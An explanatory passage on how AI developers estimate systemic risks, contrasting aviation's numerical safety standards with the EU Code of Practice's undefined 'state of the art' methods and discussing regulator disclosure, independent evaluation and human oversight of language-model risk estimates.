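Other industries already have numerical limits on risk. Murray and colleagues cite the American aviation rule that failures which would prevent a safe landing must happen less than once in a billion flight hours. Nobody could confirm this by watching one type of aircraft, because 95% confidence would require about three billion flight hours without such a failure. Engineers instead calculate the rate from parts they can test separately. The steps of an AI-assisted attack are much harder to test, partly because attackers change their methods when a defence works.

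The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI requires risk estimates but sets no comparable standard for making them. It applies to signatories that provide the most advanced models, and the systemic risks it covers include cyberattacks, loss of control over AI, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. According to Jackson and colleagues, these companies have to model the risks and estimate their size using "state of the art" methods. The Code doesn't define these methods, and experts haven't agreed on what they are.

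This leaves developers a lot of freedom. One company could use a tested panel and publish its ranges, while another could ask a few employees for their best guesses, and both could say they had estimated the risk. Regulators could reduce the difference without waiting for a consensus on methods by asking every developer for its panel's results on seed questions, the uncorrected estimates, and the input values that would change the decision. Participants in the workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe also wanted independent evaluators to check developers' risk models, and did not want the same organisation to advise a company and later audit it.

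Regulators will also have to decide whether to accept estimates from language models. Jackson and colleagues expect policymakers to be more sceptical of these than of human judgement, even when the models are at least as accurate, because human experts have an institutional standing that automated systems may lack.

There are still good reasons to involve people. Experts are harder to test than language models, but unlike models they can declare a financial interest, answer questions at a public hearing and lose their reputation for careless work. The human oversight that Jackson and colleagues recommend can improve accuracy as well as public trust only if the overseers have the authority to reject a number and enough time to check how the model arrived at it.
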